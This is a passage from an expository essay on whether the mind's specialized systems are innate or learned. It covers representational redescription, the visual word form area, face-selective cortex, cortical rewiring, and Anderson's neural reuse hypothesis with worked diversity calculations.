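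Edouard Machery rejects her conclusion about what such disorders can tell us. In *Developmental Disorders and Cognitive Architecture*, he maintains that they do provide evidence about the components of the mind. His view has some merit, because an uneven profile must have some cause, and domain-relevant mechanisms are also components that differ from one another. The Williams syndrome studies undermine a narrower inference, from an adult's weak ability to a module that was broken at birth.

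### Representational redescription

Karmiloff-Smith proposed another process alongside modularization, because a child whose skills only became faster and more automatic would be efficient but inflexible. This process, which she called representational redescription, recodes knowledge already in the system into a form that other parts of the mind can use.

The idea grew out of experiments in which children tried to balance wooden blocks on a thin metal bar. Some blocks were heavier at one end, sometimes because of a hidden weight. Four- and five-year-olds moved each block about until they felt it balance, and they eventually succeeded. Six- and seven-year-olds often did worse because they believed that things balance in the middle and kept starting there. Eight- and nine-year-olds also had a theory, but they could adjust it, and some could explain that a block is sometimes heavier on one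 side. Thomas and Johnson compare this to the way children first say "thought", later say "thinked" because they have found a general rule, and finally learn where the rule applies.

Karmiloff-Smith distinguished four levels of knowledge:

- *Implicit (I):* the child has a procedure that works, but she can't take it apart or use pieces of it elsewhere.
- *Explicit 1 (E1):* she has recoded the knowledge in a more general form, though she is not yet conscious of it. The theory of the six-year-olds, who acted on it without stating it, is an example.
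- *Explicit 2 (E2):* the knowledge is available to consciousness, but not yet in words.
- *Explicit 3 (E3):* she can put it into words.

Her study of drawing shows what recoding adds. She asked children to draw a person, a house or an animal that doesn't exist. Those aged four to six mostly changed the size or shape of a part, for example by giving a man a square head. Those aged eight to ten also moved parts around or combined categories, as in a creature that was half human and half animal. To test whether the younger children just lacked imagination, she asked eight others of that age to draw a man with two heads. Seven of them drew two heads but gave each one its own body, arms and legs. They had the idea of a two-headed man, but they could only run through the whole procedure for drawing a man.

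Piaget held that progress came largely from conflict and failure, whereas redescription begins after a child has succeeded. The four-year-olds could already balance the blocks, so something other than failure at the task must have pushed them to form a theory.

In 2015, Karmiloff-Smith herself connected her account to global workspace theory by comparing redescription to the sharing of information in Dehaene's workspace. Modularization would produce the specialists, and redescription would make some of their information available to consciousness without slowing them down. However, broadcast takes a fraction of a second, while redescription may take years. Redescription could help explain why a specialist has anything to broadcast that others can use, but it would not replace broadcast.

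### Whether a network can know what it has learned

The philosopher Andy Clark and Karmiloff-Smith applied the idea to artificial networks in *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993). Suppose a simple network learns to turn written words into speech sounds. Its weights must in some sense reflect the difference between vowels and consonants, and a researcher can find groups of similar activity patterns that correspond to them. The network can use this distinction to pronounce words, but it can't apply it to a new task or examine it as a piece of knowledge. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith concluded that such a network remains at the implicit level, however well it performs, and would need some further process to reach the other levels.

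Their argument concerned small networks that learned a single task, so it does not automatically extend to large language models, which use what they have learned across many tasks. In 2026, researchers proposed that one such model had developed a shared set of reportable representations, the J-space. The distinction is still useful, though, because a specialist's good performance doesn't establish that anything else in the system can use its knowledge.

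The psychologist Axel Cleeremans later made redescription part of a theory of consciousness. In *The Radical Plasticity Thesis* (2011), he argued that the brain learns to be conscious by continually and unconsciously learning to redescribe its own activity to itself. A system can be sensitive to something without being aware of it, as a thermostat is sensitive to temperature. Cleeremans thought that to be aware, a system also needs learned representations of its own internal states. In simulations with colleagues, he trained one network on a task and gave a second network information about the first one's states. The second network learned to bet high or low on whether the first had answered correctly.

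Cleeremans's proposal is closer to a higher-order theory than to workspace theory. On a higher-order theory, a state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in it. A monitoring network could learn to place good bets without broadcasting anything. But the proposal also implies that a system could acquire both its specialists and its access to them through learning.

Nobody has worked out exactly how redescription happens. Michael Thomas tried to model it after joining Karmiloff-Smith's research unit in 1998, and he recalls the difficulty in *Quo vadis modularity in the 2020s?*, a chapter written with Daniel Brady. Perhaps a system that has mastered a task then reorganizes its own knowledge, but it's unclear what would drive the reorganization. Or perhaps the knowledge stays as it is, and existing connections to other systems grow stronger once the knowledge has a structure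 those systems can use. Thomas could not decide between these possibilities, or a mixture of them, and so could not build the model. If the second is right, a specialist could become more accessible to other systems without changing much itself.

### Is an automatic skill a module?

Fodor reviewed *Beyond Modularity* and reprinted the review in *In Critical Condition* (1998). His definition of a module creates a difficulty for Karmiloff-Smith's use of the word. Practice makes many skills fast and automatic, but a Fodorian module must also be encapsulated, meaning closed to information from elsewhere in the mind, and a fast, automatic skill may not be. A pianist can play a familiar piece without thinking about her fingers, yet she will play it more quietly if someone tells her that a baby is asleep next door.

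To show that a child has developed an encapsulated process, an experimenter would have to give the child relevant information and find that it doesn't affect the process, just as knowing that the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are equal doesn't change how they look. The Williams syndrome studies instead tested how specialized certain abilities are and how they change with age. In 2015 Karmiloff-Smith described the outcome of development as "relative modularization" and equated it with functional specificity. This is a weaker claim than saying that children acquire Fodorian modules, and her evidence supports it better. Encapsulation could still be learned, and the process that looks up word meanings in Baars's example may be a case of this.

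Bonatti raised a different problem in *How far beyond modularity?* (1997). He questioned whether Karmiloff-Smith's criticisms of modularity hit their target and how much better redescription is as an explanation, and he thought "the mystery of the cognitive clock" was a problem for her in both cases. Her theory does have trouble explaining timing. If mastery allows redescription to begin, it's puzzling that some knowledge takes years to become explicit and some never does. Thomas and Johnson mention syntax, which adults use expertly without being able to state most of its rules. They also ask what limits the rate of redescription and whether it really differs from ordinary learning. A nativist can answer questions about timing by appealing to maturation, but this only helps if someone can explain what controls the timetable.

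Thomas and Brady think Fodor's theory was hard to refute because his list of features was never a strict definition. For example, recognizing printed words is fast and automatic, and a brain injury can remove it selectively, but people have to learn it. Fodor could reply that some modules are learned.

They also describe how the meaning of "module" has changed in neuroscience. Researchers now often represent the brain as a network of regions and call a group of regions a module if its members have dense connections with one another and few with the rest, or if their activity rises and falls together. Modules defined by these measurements may change with age. In one study of more than 300 people, intelligence was unrelated to how modular the whole brain was, but it was related to the connections of particular regions. Such findings provide little evidence about innateness and no direct evidence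 about what information a process can use.

Thomas and Brady doubt that psychologists will return to Fodor's modules, because brain regions interact too much for strict encapsulation. But they believe he was right that some processes are hard to change through knowledge or practice. Teenagers who spend hundreds of hours on action video games get better at directing their attention deliberately, but the games don't seem to improve the automatic attention that a sudden flash attracts, even though players would benefit. This may be because automatic attention develops very early and relies largely on structures beneath the cortex, which may change less in later life. If so, the brain may contain some specialists close to Fodor's description and others that owe much more to experience.

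## Reading, faces and rewired cortex as tests of learned specialization

The specialist for printed words is the strongest candidate for a learned one. Ghuman, Fiez and Boring (2026), in *The reading brain*, point out that literacy has been widespread for only a few hundred years, so the circuits behind it cannot have evolved for it. Yet every literate adult seems to have a small region on the underside of the left hemisphere, called the visual word form area, that responds to written words, whatever the writing system. Damage at or near this area can leave a person able to read only letter by letter, so the area evidently contributes to reading rather than just being active during it.

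### How the word area appears

Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010), in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, scanned 63 Portuguese and Brazilian adults using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks neural activity indirectly through changes in the blood. Ten could not read, 22 had never gone to school but had learned to read as adults, and 31 had learned as children. Most earlier research had compared illiterate adults only with people who had gone to school, so it could not separate the effects of reading from those of schooling.

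The word area responded more strongly to writing in people who read better. This was also true among people who had never gone to school, so learning to read in adulthood is enough to produce the response. The response to strings of letters still rose with reading skill when the researchers measured it at the spot in each person's brain that responded most to writing. They did this because averaging could have hidden an equally strong response in illiterate people if its location varied from person to person. Reading skill accounted for almost half of the variation between people in the response at that spot. Most of the increase came with basic literacy, and greater fluency added little.

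The word area also responds to faces and tools, among other things. Its response to faces was weaker in readers than in illiterate people of similar social background, which suggests that words and faces compete for cortical space. But the effect was modest. The spots that responded most to faces were just as active in good readers, and only tissue some distance away was less active. The competition also seemed to occur mainly in people who had learned to read as children.

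Comparing different people can't show what the word area did before a person learned to read. Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, therefore followed ten French six-year-olds through their first year of school and scanned each of them six or seven times. During the scans, the children looked for the cartoon character Waldo among pictures of words, numbers, tools, houses, faces and bodies. Before school and at its start, no region preferred words. About four months later, a word area had appeared, already in the place where adults have it. By the end, eight of the ten children had a clear word area, and one of the two who didn't was the second-weakest reader in the group.

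The researchers then checked the early scans to see what the future word area had responded to. It had responded weakly to tools and hardly at all to faces. Once the children could read, it still responded to tools, but more strongly to words. By contrast, the regions for faces, houses, tools and bodies already had their preferences in the first scan.

These results only partly fit Karmiloff-Smith's account, in which several circuits compete for the same input and activity gradually narrows to the winner. The amount of tissue that responded to words grew quickly and then shrank by nearly half. Parietal areas that seem to support slow, effortful reading were also active only temporarily. But the word area itself didn't move around before it settled.

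### Why it appears in the same place

Connections to the rest of the brain probably help determine where the word area develops. Researchers scanned children at age five, before they could read, and again at eight. At five, the future word area responded no more to letters than to faces or invented characters. In other children, who could already read at five, the area did prefer letters, so the method could detect such a preference.

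The same researchers traced the nerve fibres that linked each small piece of visual cortex to other regions in 11 of the children at age five, when they could not yet read. They trained a statistical model on ten of the children to relate a piece's connections at five to its response to words at eight, then used it to predict which parts of the eleventh child's visual cortex would respond to words. They repeated this for each child. On average, the predicted word area was only 1.3 millimetres from the real one. A child's own connections at five predicted these responses better than the average of the other children's word responses at eight. The future word area had stronger connections than the neighbouring face area to several regions that probably process language.

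Five-year-olds have been listening to speech for years, so experience could have produced some of these connections. But Li, Osher and colleagues (2020), in *Innate connectivity patterns drive the development of the visual word form area*, found something similar in babies scanned within a week of birth. Activity in the future word area already correlated more closely with activity in the future language regions than activity in neighbouring visual regions did. The evidence that connections determine the word area's place is still correlational, because nobody has changed a child's connections to see whether the area moves. Learning to read may also change the connections. According to *Functional Connectivity Fingerprints of Emerging Reading Skill* (2026), the word area was better connected with the visual region behind it in beginning readers than in children who could not yet read.

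### Neuronal recycling

Dehaene and the neurologist Laurent Cohen proposed in 2007 that reading depends on "neuronal recycling", in which a child who learns to read reuses cortex whose existing properties happen to suit the task. The cortex that becomes the word area appears to handle fine detail at the centre of gaze, to be sensitive to the line junctions that give letters their shapes, and to have connections to language areas. Cultures may also have contributed to this fit by keeping the letter shapes that human visual cortex learns most easily.

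On the original theory, reading should compete with the cortex's earlier functions. The French children showed no loss of those functions, so Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues revised the theory. They now suggest that visual cortex contains patches already committed to faces or tools, mixed with uncommitted patches, and that words take over the uncommitted ones. In a child who never learns to read, responses to faces and tools would gradually spread into those patches instead. This would explain why illiterate adults respond more to faces in this area, even though the children who learned to read didn't lose any response to faces.

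Dehaene also helped create the neuronal workspace model, whose simulation of the Stroop task included units for printed words. He therefore accepts that education can produce at least one specialist.

Of the four claims in the fixed-architecture criterion, innate origin is false of the word area, although some of the connections that guide its placement may be innate. The area does have a definite location and, as far as anyone has tested, is stable over time, since the children's pattern of responses to words changed little over the next year and a half. Dedicated hardware is harder to judge because each fMRI measurement covered a cube of tissue three millimetres across, which contains a vast number of neurons. A cube that responds to both words and tools may contain separate cells for each, or the same cells may respond to both.

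Fodor thought it would be astonishing if experience produced specialized neural structures on a large scale. The word area is small and depends heavily on existing structure, so he could have accepted it without giving up his general view. But its existence refutes any stricter rule that specialized, predictably located cortex must be innate.

### Heyes on culturally inherited mechanisms

In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Heyes argues that much of what is distinctive about human thinking develops the way reading does. In her view, babies start with powerful general ways of learning and small biases, such as a tendency to attend to faces. They then develop specialized mechanisms by learning from other people, so culture rather than genes passes these mechanisms from one generation to the next.

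Gerrans (2023), in *Cecelia Heyes's Cognitive Gadgets*, explains why reading is so important to Heyes's case. Evolutionary psychologists often infer that a mental ability is genetically specified because it develops on a regular schedule, depends on a particular part of the brain and can be impaired while other abilities remain intact. Reading has all these features but is not genetically specified, so they are not sufficient evidence of an innate module. If a society gave up reading, its members would no longer develop the circuitry for it.

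Heyes extends the argument to imitation, language and mind reading (her term for theory of mind). There is some good evidence for the argument about imitation. Gerrans reports that the most comprehensive controlled study found no imitation in infants. Newborns do stick out their tongues when an adult does, which many psychologists took as proof that people are born able to imitate. But infants stick out their tongues when they are excited, and a face close to theirs with its tongue out excites them.

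Mind reading is harder for Heyes to explain. She thinks that children learn it largely from conversations about what people think and want, so it should come after language. But suppose someone sees a toy in one box and leaves the room, and another person moves it to a second box. When the first person comes back, very young infants look quickly towards the first box, as if they expected that person to search there. Chimpanzees, which have no language, do the same. Heyes replies that the infants and chimpanzees have learned to associate the person with the first box and don't represent anyone's beliefs. Gerrans thinks this could be right, but researchers will then have to find out which associations explain the behavior in each experiment, and a nativist may well find those explanations ad hoc.

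Reading is also an unusually favourable example because it takes years of deliberate teaching, whereas children learn to speak with much less instruction. It shows that culture can produce a specialist with a definite location, but we need separate evidence to tell whether culture also produced the specialists for language or mind reading. If Heyes is right about those, the claim of innate origin is false for them too, though the other three claims could still be true.

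### Faces in monkeys and infants

Unlike writing, faces have mattered to primates for millions of years, so natural selection has had plenty of time to produce a specialist for them. Adult monkeys and humans have several patches of cortex that respond much more to faces than to other things. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* describes scans of four infant macaques that grew up with their mothers. The experimenters followed two of them closely from the age of ten days until they were more than two years old. Strongly face-selective patches emerged only after birth, during the first year.

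The slow appearance of face-selective regions could be due to maturation. To find out whether seeing faces matters, Arcaro and colleagues raised macaques from birth without letting them see faces. They published the work in 2017 and later summarized it in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*. The animals' caretakers wore masks but left their hands and bodies visible. Dividers kept the animals from seeing other monkeys, though they could still hear and smell them. Scans after a year showed no face patches. The regions for hands, bodies and scenes had developed in their usual places, so general underdevelopment of the visual cortex could not explain the missing patches. Even after the animals began to see faces, their face-selective regions never became as strong as those of other monkeys.

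Experience may still trigger innate machinery rather than produce specialization through learning, as it may in the visual system in general. But the result is hard for a strict nativist to explain, because only the region for the missing category failed to develop.

However, some interest in faces appears to be innate. *Face processing in animal models* cites experiments in which Japanese macaques raised for several months without seeing faces still preferred to look at them, whether human or monkey. Once the experimenters let them see only one kind of face, their preference narrowed towards that kind. This is close to the combination of a small bias and practice that Karmiloff-Smith had in mind.

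Human infants are harder to scan, and the results have changed as the methods improved. *Organization of high-level visual cortex in human infants* (2017) compared responses to faces and objects in six babies and found no region that clearly responded more to faces. In 2022, Kosakowski and colleagues reported such regions in babies who watched videos of faces, bodies, objects and scenes. *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy* (2024) adds a region in the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, that responds to socially relevant things in adults. This region already responded more to faces in the younger babies, and the difference did not change detectably with age.

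Scalp recordings of electrical activity point to a somewhat later start. *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains* (2024) reports responses to faces over the visual areas at the back of the head only after about four months. Scalp recordings and fMRI measure different things, so the two findings may not conflict. *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy* (2026) reports scene-selective responses in babies of two to nine months, before they can move around on their own, so the regions involved don't need practice at navigating to become selective.

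An early response is not necessarily innate. Babies see many faces in their first weeks, and the French children needed only a few months at school to develop a word area. The infant scans put an upper limit on how long specialization takes, but the monkey results are better evidence on whether seeing faces is necessary.

### Face responses without sight

People blind from birth offer a test in humans. Ratan Murty, Kanwisher and their colleagues at MIT scanned 15 blind and 15 sighted people as the participants explored objects by touch. Discover's *Face Selectivity in the Blind Brain* describes how a turntable brought 3D-printed faces and other shapes to their hands. The blind participants had a face-selective region in the same part of the brain as sighted people. Earlier, *Development of visual category selectivity in ventral visual cortex* (2017) reported a similar conclusion after researchers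 played sounds related to faces, bodies, scenes and objects to 14 people blind from birth.

This result need not contradict the monkey experiment, because the blind participants did have experience of faces. They had spent their lives among people, and they could feel their own faces and sometimes other people's. The experiment on touch shows that this region can prefer faces in people who have never seen one, but it doesn't rule out learning. Kanwisher told MIT News that visual input probably does play a role in sighted people.

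*Visual experience contributes to separation of face and language responses* (2024) describes experiments in which twenty people blind from birth touched faces, read braille and listened to speech. Their responses to language and to faces overlapped in the left hemisphere, whereas sighted people's responses to written words and to faces were in separate places. The researchers suspect that this part of the brain has an innate bias towards anything useful for communication, and that sight then helps to divide it into specialists.

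The face specialist therefore has a definite location, even in people who have never seen a face. Innate biases towards faces or communication seem to contribute to it, but the finished specialist depends on experience, at least in monkeys. The evidence counts against dedicated hardware, since the tissue that separates faces from language in sighted people does not do so in people born blind. As for stability, the monkeys did not catch up after a year without faces, which suggests that experience has its greatest effect early in life.

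### Visual input in the auditory cortex

Experiments on ferrets tested whether cortex that normally serves one sense could serve another. In one-day-old animals, surgeons redirected nerve fibres from the eye to a relay station that normally carries sound signals to the auditory cortex. When the ferrets grew up, their auditory cortex responded to light. It contained patches of cells that responded most strongly to lines at particular angles, similar to those in normal visual cortex, and its internal connections had also come to resemble those of visual cortex.

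In a later experiment, ferrets with this rewiring on one side learned to respond one way to lights and another way to sounds. Their ability to detect lights changed little after damage to the ordinary visual pathway on that side, but was greatly impaired after damage to the rewired auditory cortex. So the animals were using their auditory cortex to see, in at least a basic sense.

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, interpret these results more cautiously. They think a piece of cortex has reorganized only if it receives a new input, performs a computation it would not normally perform, and both changes affect behaviour. The surgeons supplied the new input, and the patches for angled lines look like a new computation. But the behavioural test only required the ferrets to notice a light, which they could do without those patches. Makin and Krakauer conclude that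 the auditory cortex may have applied an existing, general ability to detect signals to input from a new source. The original experimenters also thought that auditory and visual cortex might perform similar operations on whatever they receive.

Even on this interpretation, the auditory cortex is not reserved for hearing, so the experiment counts against dedicated hardware. The detailed structure of the rewired cortex also depended partly on its input, which is some evidence against an innate origin. The experiment does not test stability, because the surgeons operated before the cortex had developed its usual function.

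Makin and Krakauer describe an experiment on mice that bears more directly on what happens afterwards. In a mouse's brain, each whisker has its own small cluster of cells, called a barrel, which also contains some cells that respond to neighbouring whiskers. Researchers destroyed one barrel to see whether the surrounding cells would take over responding to its whisker. The number of surrounding cells that responded to that whisker did not rise above the original level. When the researchers plucked out all the other whiskers, so that the mouse had to rely on this one, the cells that already responded to it became more responsive to it.

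Changes of this kind can look larger than they are. Scientists often map the cortex by labelling each spot with whatever it responds to most. If a spot responds 55 per cent to one whisker and 45 per cent to another, a small shift in the balance changes its label, even though its cells do the same kind of work as before. Makin and Krakauer think many reports of one function taking over another's territory come from this way of mapping.

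### Language in the visual cortex of blind people

In people blind from birth, parts of the visual cortex respond to spoken sentences, other parts to arithmetic, and others to tasks that require holding back a response. Dziȩgiel-Fivet, Beck and Jednoróg (2023), in *The role of the left ventral occipitotemporal cortex in speech processing*, studied 50 blind and 54 sighted people, examining the part of the left hemisphere that contains the word area. In the sighted participants, this part responded to speech only when they had to judge rhymes, and only in a section specific to speech. In the blind participants, it responded to speech whatever the task, including in the section for reading.

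*Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* (Tian, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared 475 infants, most of them a few weeks old at most, with 30 blind and 50 sighted adults. A scanner recorded which brain regions' activity rose and fell together while the participants lay without a task to do. In sighted adults, activity in the visual areas beyond the primary visual cortex was more closely correlated with activity in regions for hearing, touch and movement than with activity in the prefrontal cortex, which supports language and reasoning. In blind adults, the correlation with the prefrontal cortex was stronger, and the infants resembled the blind adults. These results suggest that it is only partly right to think every brain begins with visual cortex prepared for sight, which blindness then frees for other work.

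This gives some support to Makin and Krakauer, because the links that let blind people use visual cortex for language may be present from the beginning. Blindness would then preserve or strengthen an existing potential. But blindness also appears to produce patterns of connectivity that infants lack. In blind adults, activity in visual areas is much more correlated with activity in the prefrontal cortex on the same side of the brain than on the opposite side, while infants resemble sighted adults. The visual areas that respond to language in blind adults are also most correlated with the prefrontal areas for language. Tian and colleagues did not find this pattern in infants, though they warn that the adult areas may not line up exactly with the same places in a baby's brain.

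Makin and Krakauer's position is hard to test if they can describe the prior capacity so broadly that almost anything a piece of cortex comes to do counts as something it could always do. To make the position testable, they would have to specify the capacity in advance and show that sighted people's visual cortex has it too. Their objection to reorganization is also largely compatible with learned specialists. A child's word area might use the same basic computations that the cortex used for other shapes, and still contribute far more to reading than to most other tasks.

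The language areas in blind people's visual cortex have fairly predictable locations, but their job cannot be fixed at birth, since the same tissue serves vision in sighted people. Yet the people in these studies had never been able to see, so their visual cortex had no established visual job to lose. The ferrets were newborns, and the French children's word area grew in cortex that had only a weak preference for anything. These findings are evidence that experience helps to decide what a piece of cortex will specialize in. They are much weaker evidence that a mature specialist can switch to an unrelated job, and the mouse results suggest that such switches may be rare.

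## Anderson on brain regions that serve many functions

Anderson (2010), in *Neural reuse*, argued that a brain circuit established for one purpose commonly acquires others, either in evolution or as an individual develops, and often keeps the first. Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, is a standard example. Neurologists have long associated it with speech, but it is also active when people prepare a movement, watch someone else act or listen to music. If most of the brain is like this, few specialists have dedicated circuits.

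Reuse differs from plasticity as neuroscientists usually understand it. The rewired ferrets are an extreme case of that plasticity. In reuse, a circuit can acquire new uses after its first is well established, without any injury or loss of a sense. The circuit itself may hardly change, because it needs only a working connection to new partners, so its old function can survive. Anderson points out that many sorting programs can sort letters as easily as numbers. Nobody has to rewrite such a program to sort letters, and it can still sort numbers afterwards.

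Dehaene's neuronal recycling is a related idea about skills that people have to learn, such as reading. Anderson's own version, which he calls the massive redeployment hypothesis, is about evolution. He reasons that evolution would often favour reusing existing circuits over building new ones, and he draws three predictions from this:

1. A typical region serves many different functions.
2. Regions that evolved earlier serve more functions, since they have been available for longer.
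3. Functions that evolved later use more regions, and these are more scattered. By then there were more useful circuits to draw on, and they were unlikely to be next to one another.

### What the imaging studies found

To test the first prediction, Anderson combined the results of 1,469 fMRI experiments on healthy adults. They covered 11 domains: carrying out actions, inhibiting them, observing them, vision, hearing, attention, emotion, language, mathematics, memory and reasoning. Each experiment subtracted brain activity during a control task from activity during the main task. For example, if people read words in the main task and look at meaningless shapes in the control task, the subtraction should remove most of the activity that comes from merely seeing something. He then counted the domains in which each region was active, first with the cortex divided into large regions and then with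 much smaller ones.

| | 66 large regions | 998 small regions |
|---|---|---|
| Active in at least one domain | 66 | 968 |
| Active in two or more domains | 65 | 889 |
| Average number of domains per active region | 9.1 | 4.3 |

Reuse also occurred outside the regions for perception and action. Of the 196 small regions active in neither, 143 served at least two domains.

The evidence also supported the third prediction fairly well. In an earlier analysis, language used the most scattered regions, followed by reasoning, memory, emotion, mental imagery, vision, action and attention. Many of the differences between neighbours on this list were too small to be reliable, but language was significantly more scattered than vision, action or attention. Anderson thinks the scatter also suggests that each patch of cortex is suited to some kinds of work and not others. If any patch could do any job,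 a new function should use one compact area, because long connections take up more space and energy. But "language" is a broad label, covering everything from recognizing speech sounds to understanding stories, and this may account for some of the scatter.

The evidence for the second prediction is weak. Anderson assumed that areas nearer the back of the brain are older and found that they served somewhat more domains. The correlation was about 0.3, so position accounted for about a tenth of the variation. Vilarroya, in a reply published with the article, called the assumption about age highly contentious. Another measure also ranks the regions differently. *A graph representation of functional diversity of brain regions* (2019) scored each region by how much its immediate neighbours in the brain's network differ from one another. Regions in the frontoparietal network, which supports many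 demanding tasks, scored higher than visual and auditory regions.

### Measuring how diverse a region is

A simple count treats a region with 99 activations in language and one in vision the same as a region with 50 in each. Anderson and Pessoa (2011), in *Quantifying the diversity of neural activations in individual brain regions*, therefore adapted a measure that social scientists use for the diversity of neighbourhoods. Let *p* be the share of a region's activations that belongs to one domain. With 11 domains, a perfectly even spread would give each a share of 1/11, or about 0.091. The measure is:

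*s* = √[sum of (*p* − 0.091)² over all 11 domains ÷ 11]

diversity = 1 − *s* ÷ 0.287

The largest value *s* can have is 0.287, when all the activations are in one domain. Diversity therefore ranges from 0, for a region active in a single domain, to 1, for a region equally active in all of them.

One small region in the right parietal lobe was active in nine experiments. Imagining actions accounted for 42 per cent of its activations, carrying out actions for 27, reasoning for 20 and working memory for 11. The calculation goes as follows:

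1. Subtract 0.091 from each share and square the result. This gives 0.108, 0.032, 0.012 and almost 0 for the four active domains, and 0.008 for each of the seven empty ones.
2. Add these up, which gives about 0.21.
3. Divide by 11 and take the square root, so that *s* is about 0.138.
4. Divide by 0.287 to get 0.48, and subtract this from 1. The diversity is 0.52.

This was also the average for the small regions, while large regions averaged 0.70. For comparison, a region with activity split evenly between two domains would score 0.33, and one with activity split evenly among six would score 0.71. Only two of the 595 small regions with enough data scored 0, and both were active only when people carried out actions.

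Scarce data lower a region's score, which may partly explain why the small regions scored lower. Each was active in only about 11 experiments on average. Even a region equally involved in all 11 domains would typically score only about 0.7 if the database held just ten activations for it. Anderson and Pessoa found that regions with more data tended to score higher, but they could not say whether more experiments would raise scores across the brain.

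A region that serves many task domains can still be used more by one than by the others. The left inferior temporal cortex had an average diversity score for a large region, yet 34 per cent of its activations came from language tasks. Anderson and Pessoa also calculated how well one could guess a task's domain from seeing a region active, by choosing the domain that used the region most. They assumed that all 11 domains were equally likely beforehand, which gave each a probability of about 9 per cent. For a typical large region, activity raised the probability of the best guess to a little under 30 per cent. Most regions therefore show some functional specialization, though it's much weaker than the label "language area" or "visual area" implies.

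### Workings and uses

Anderson distinguishes a circuit's working, the fairly simple operation it performs, from its uses, the larger activities to which that operation contributes. In his 2010 theory, a circuit has one fixed working and many uses, which is how it can contribute to activities as different as reading and moving a hand. For example, directing the eyes at something may require an operation that makes any given point on a grid the new centre. The same operation could help a person shift attention without moving her eyes, or read braille.

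Anderson and Penner-Wilger (2013), in *Neural Reuse in the Evolution and Development of the Brain*, tried to identify what one brain circuit does. Children's awareness of their fingers correlates with their grasp of number, and a spot in the left precentral gyrus, in the frontal lobe, is active in both finger and number tasks. Anderson and Penner-Wilger searched 2,603 imaging studies for other tasks that activate this spot and found 80, including some that involved attention, language, memory and emotion. Many required people to generate items, hold back a response or keep things in order.

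They proposed that the circuit provides an array of pointers, an ordered set of slots that each indicate where a piece of information is stored. They compared it to an Advent calendar with a note behind each door telling a child where in the house to find that day's treat. Such a structure could track fingers by their position and numbers by their size. They also noted that people find it harder to tell neighbouring fingers apart than distant ones, just as people find it harder to compare 3 and 4 than 1 and 9.

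This proposal is ingenious, but the evidence for it is thin. Neighbouring things are hard to tell apart in many sensory systems, as Anderson and Penner-Wilger acknowledge. Magnetic pulses to the brain can disrupt both finger awareness and number comparison, which is better evidence for a shared circuit, but the researchers who found this stimulated a different place, the left angular gyrus. Someone who already knows the list of uses can also always describe a working broadly enough to fit them, as with Makin and Krakauer's prior capacities.

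The distinction still helps with the question of innateness, because a circuit could have an innate working but only learned uses. Its working could also stay the same throughout life while its uses multiplied, so whether the circuit is stable depends on whether we mean its working or its uses. We can't determine from the imaging results how much of this is innate. Anderson and Penner-Wilger say that their picture of the adult brain does not distinguish the contribution of evolution from that of development.

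### Temporary coalitions

If language and attention use many of the same regions, they must differ in some other way, and Anderson thinks they differ in how those regions work together. To test this, Anderson and Penner-Wilger drew a network for each of ten domains, linking two regions if they were active in the same experiments more often than chance would predict. They then compared the domains in pairs, measuring overlap as twice the number of shared items divided by the total number of items in both networks. Two networks of 50 regions each, with 30 in common, would score 60 ÷ 100, or 0.6.

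| | Average overlap between domains | Overlap between random networks of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Regions | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Links between regions | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Two domains tend to share more regions, and fewer links, than chance would predict. These differences are statistically reliable but not very large.

In *After Phrenology* (2014), Anderson developed this into a general account of the brain, in which circuits form temporary coalitions to deal with a task. He called these coalitions "transiently assembled local neural subsystems". A circuit can move from one coalition to another within moments. He also moved away from the idea that each region has a single fixed working, and instead described a region by its tendencies to take part in different kinds of activity. He and his colleagues called this profile the region's functional fingerprint.

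Later brain imaging studies support the idea that regions connect with different partners in different tasks, though some change much more than others. *Both activated and less-activated regions identified by functional MRI reconfigure* (2017) compared seven tasks and found that the whole network reorganized, including regions that a standard analysis would not count as active. The frontoparietal network was among the most flexible. *Multimodal gradients unify local and global cortical organization* (2025) measured how much each area's connections changed as the same people went through nine tasks, including remembering things and watching films. The changes were largest in the medial temporal lobe, which is important for memory, and in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. They were smaller in the primary sensory areas, so "temporary coalition" may be a poor description of the first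 stages of seeing or hearing.

### What makes two coalitions distinct

Both lists of conditions for a workspace begin with several specialized systems that can operate in parallel. This condition seems awkward if specialists are coalitions of brain regions with shared members. If two hospital committees have exactly the same members, it's not obvious that there are two committees. Even if they share only one member, they can't meet at the same time when both need her.

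Anderson raised the first part of this problem against the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who thinks the mind consists of a great many modules that can share parts. Carruthers had compared the mind to a hi-fi system, whose owner can replace the speakers without changing the tape deck. Anderson thought the brain was more like a boom-box, in which the radio and the tape player share knobs and chips, so a change meant to improve one may affect the other. He argued that functions that depend on shared parts are not separately modifiable.

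In their reply, Ritchie and Carruthers point out that this doesn't follow. Two modules that share a part can still break down or improve separately if they differ elsewhere. They could even share all their parts and differ only in how those parts are connected. For example, a region that recognizes faces might serve one system that stores information about people and another that forms social bonds. Damage to the region would harm both systems, but damage elsewhere could harm only one.

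They seem to me to be right about this, and Anderson's own results help them, since his domains share many regions but few links.

To be distinct, two specialists must each have something of their own, but they can share the rest. Ritchie and Carruthers also describe their modules as using a global workspace, and they don't require modules to be innate, encapsulated or confined to one place.

Network scientists, who define a module by its dense internal connections, can measure this kind of distinctness. One common method takes the share of all links that fall inside each group, subtracts the share expected by chance, and adds up the differences. Suppose six regions form two triangles joined by a single link. Each triangle contains three of the seven links, or 0.43 of the total, compared with 0.25 expected by chance. The difference is 0.18 for each triangle, so the network scores 0.36. Adding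 two more links between the triangles lowers the score to 0.17. Distinctness on this measure is a matter of degree, and a few shared connections reduce it without eliminating it.

But a module in this sense may not be a specialist, because the measure depends on how the researcher divides the brain into regions and doesn't show what any group of regions does. In *Describing functional diversity of brain regions and brain networks*, Anderson, Kinnison and Pessoa (2013) found that some brain networks consist of regions with similar profiles, while others consist of regions with rather different ones.

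### Separate circuits that look like one

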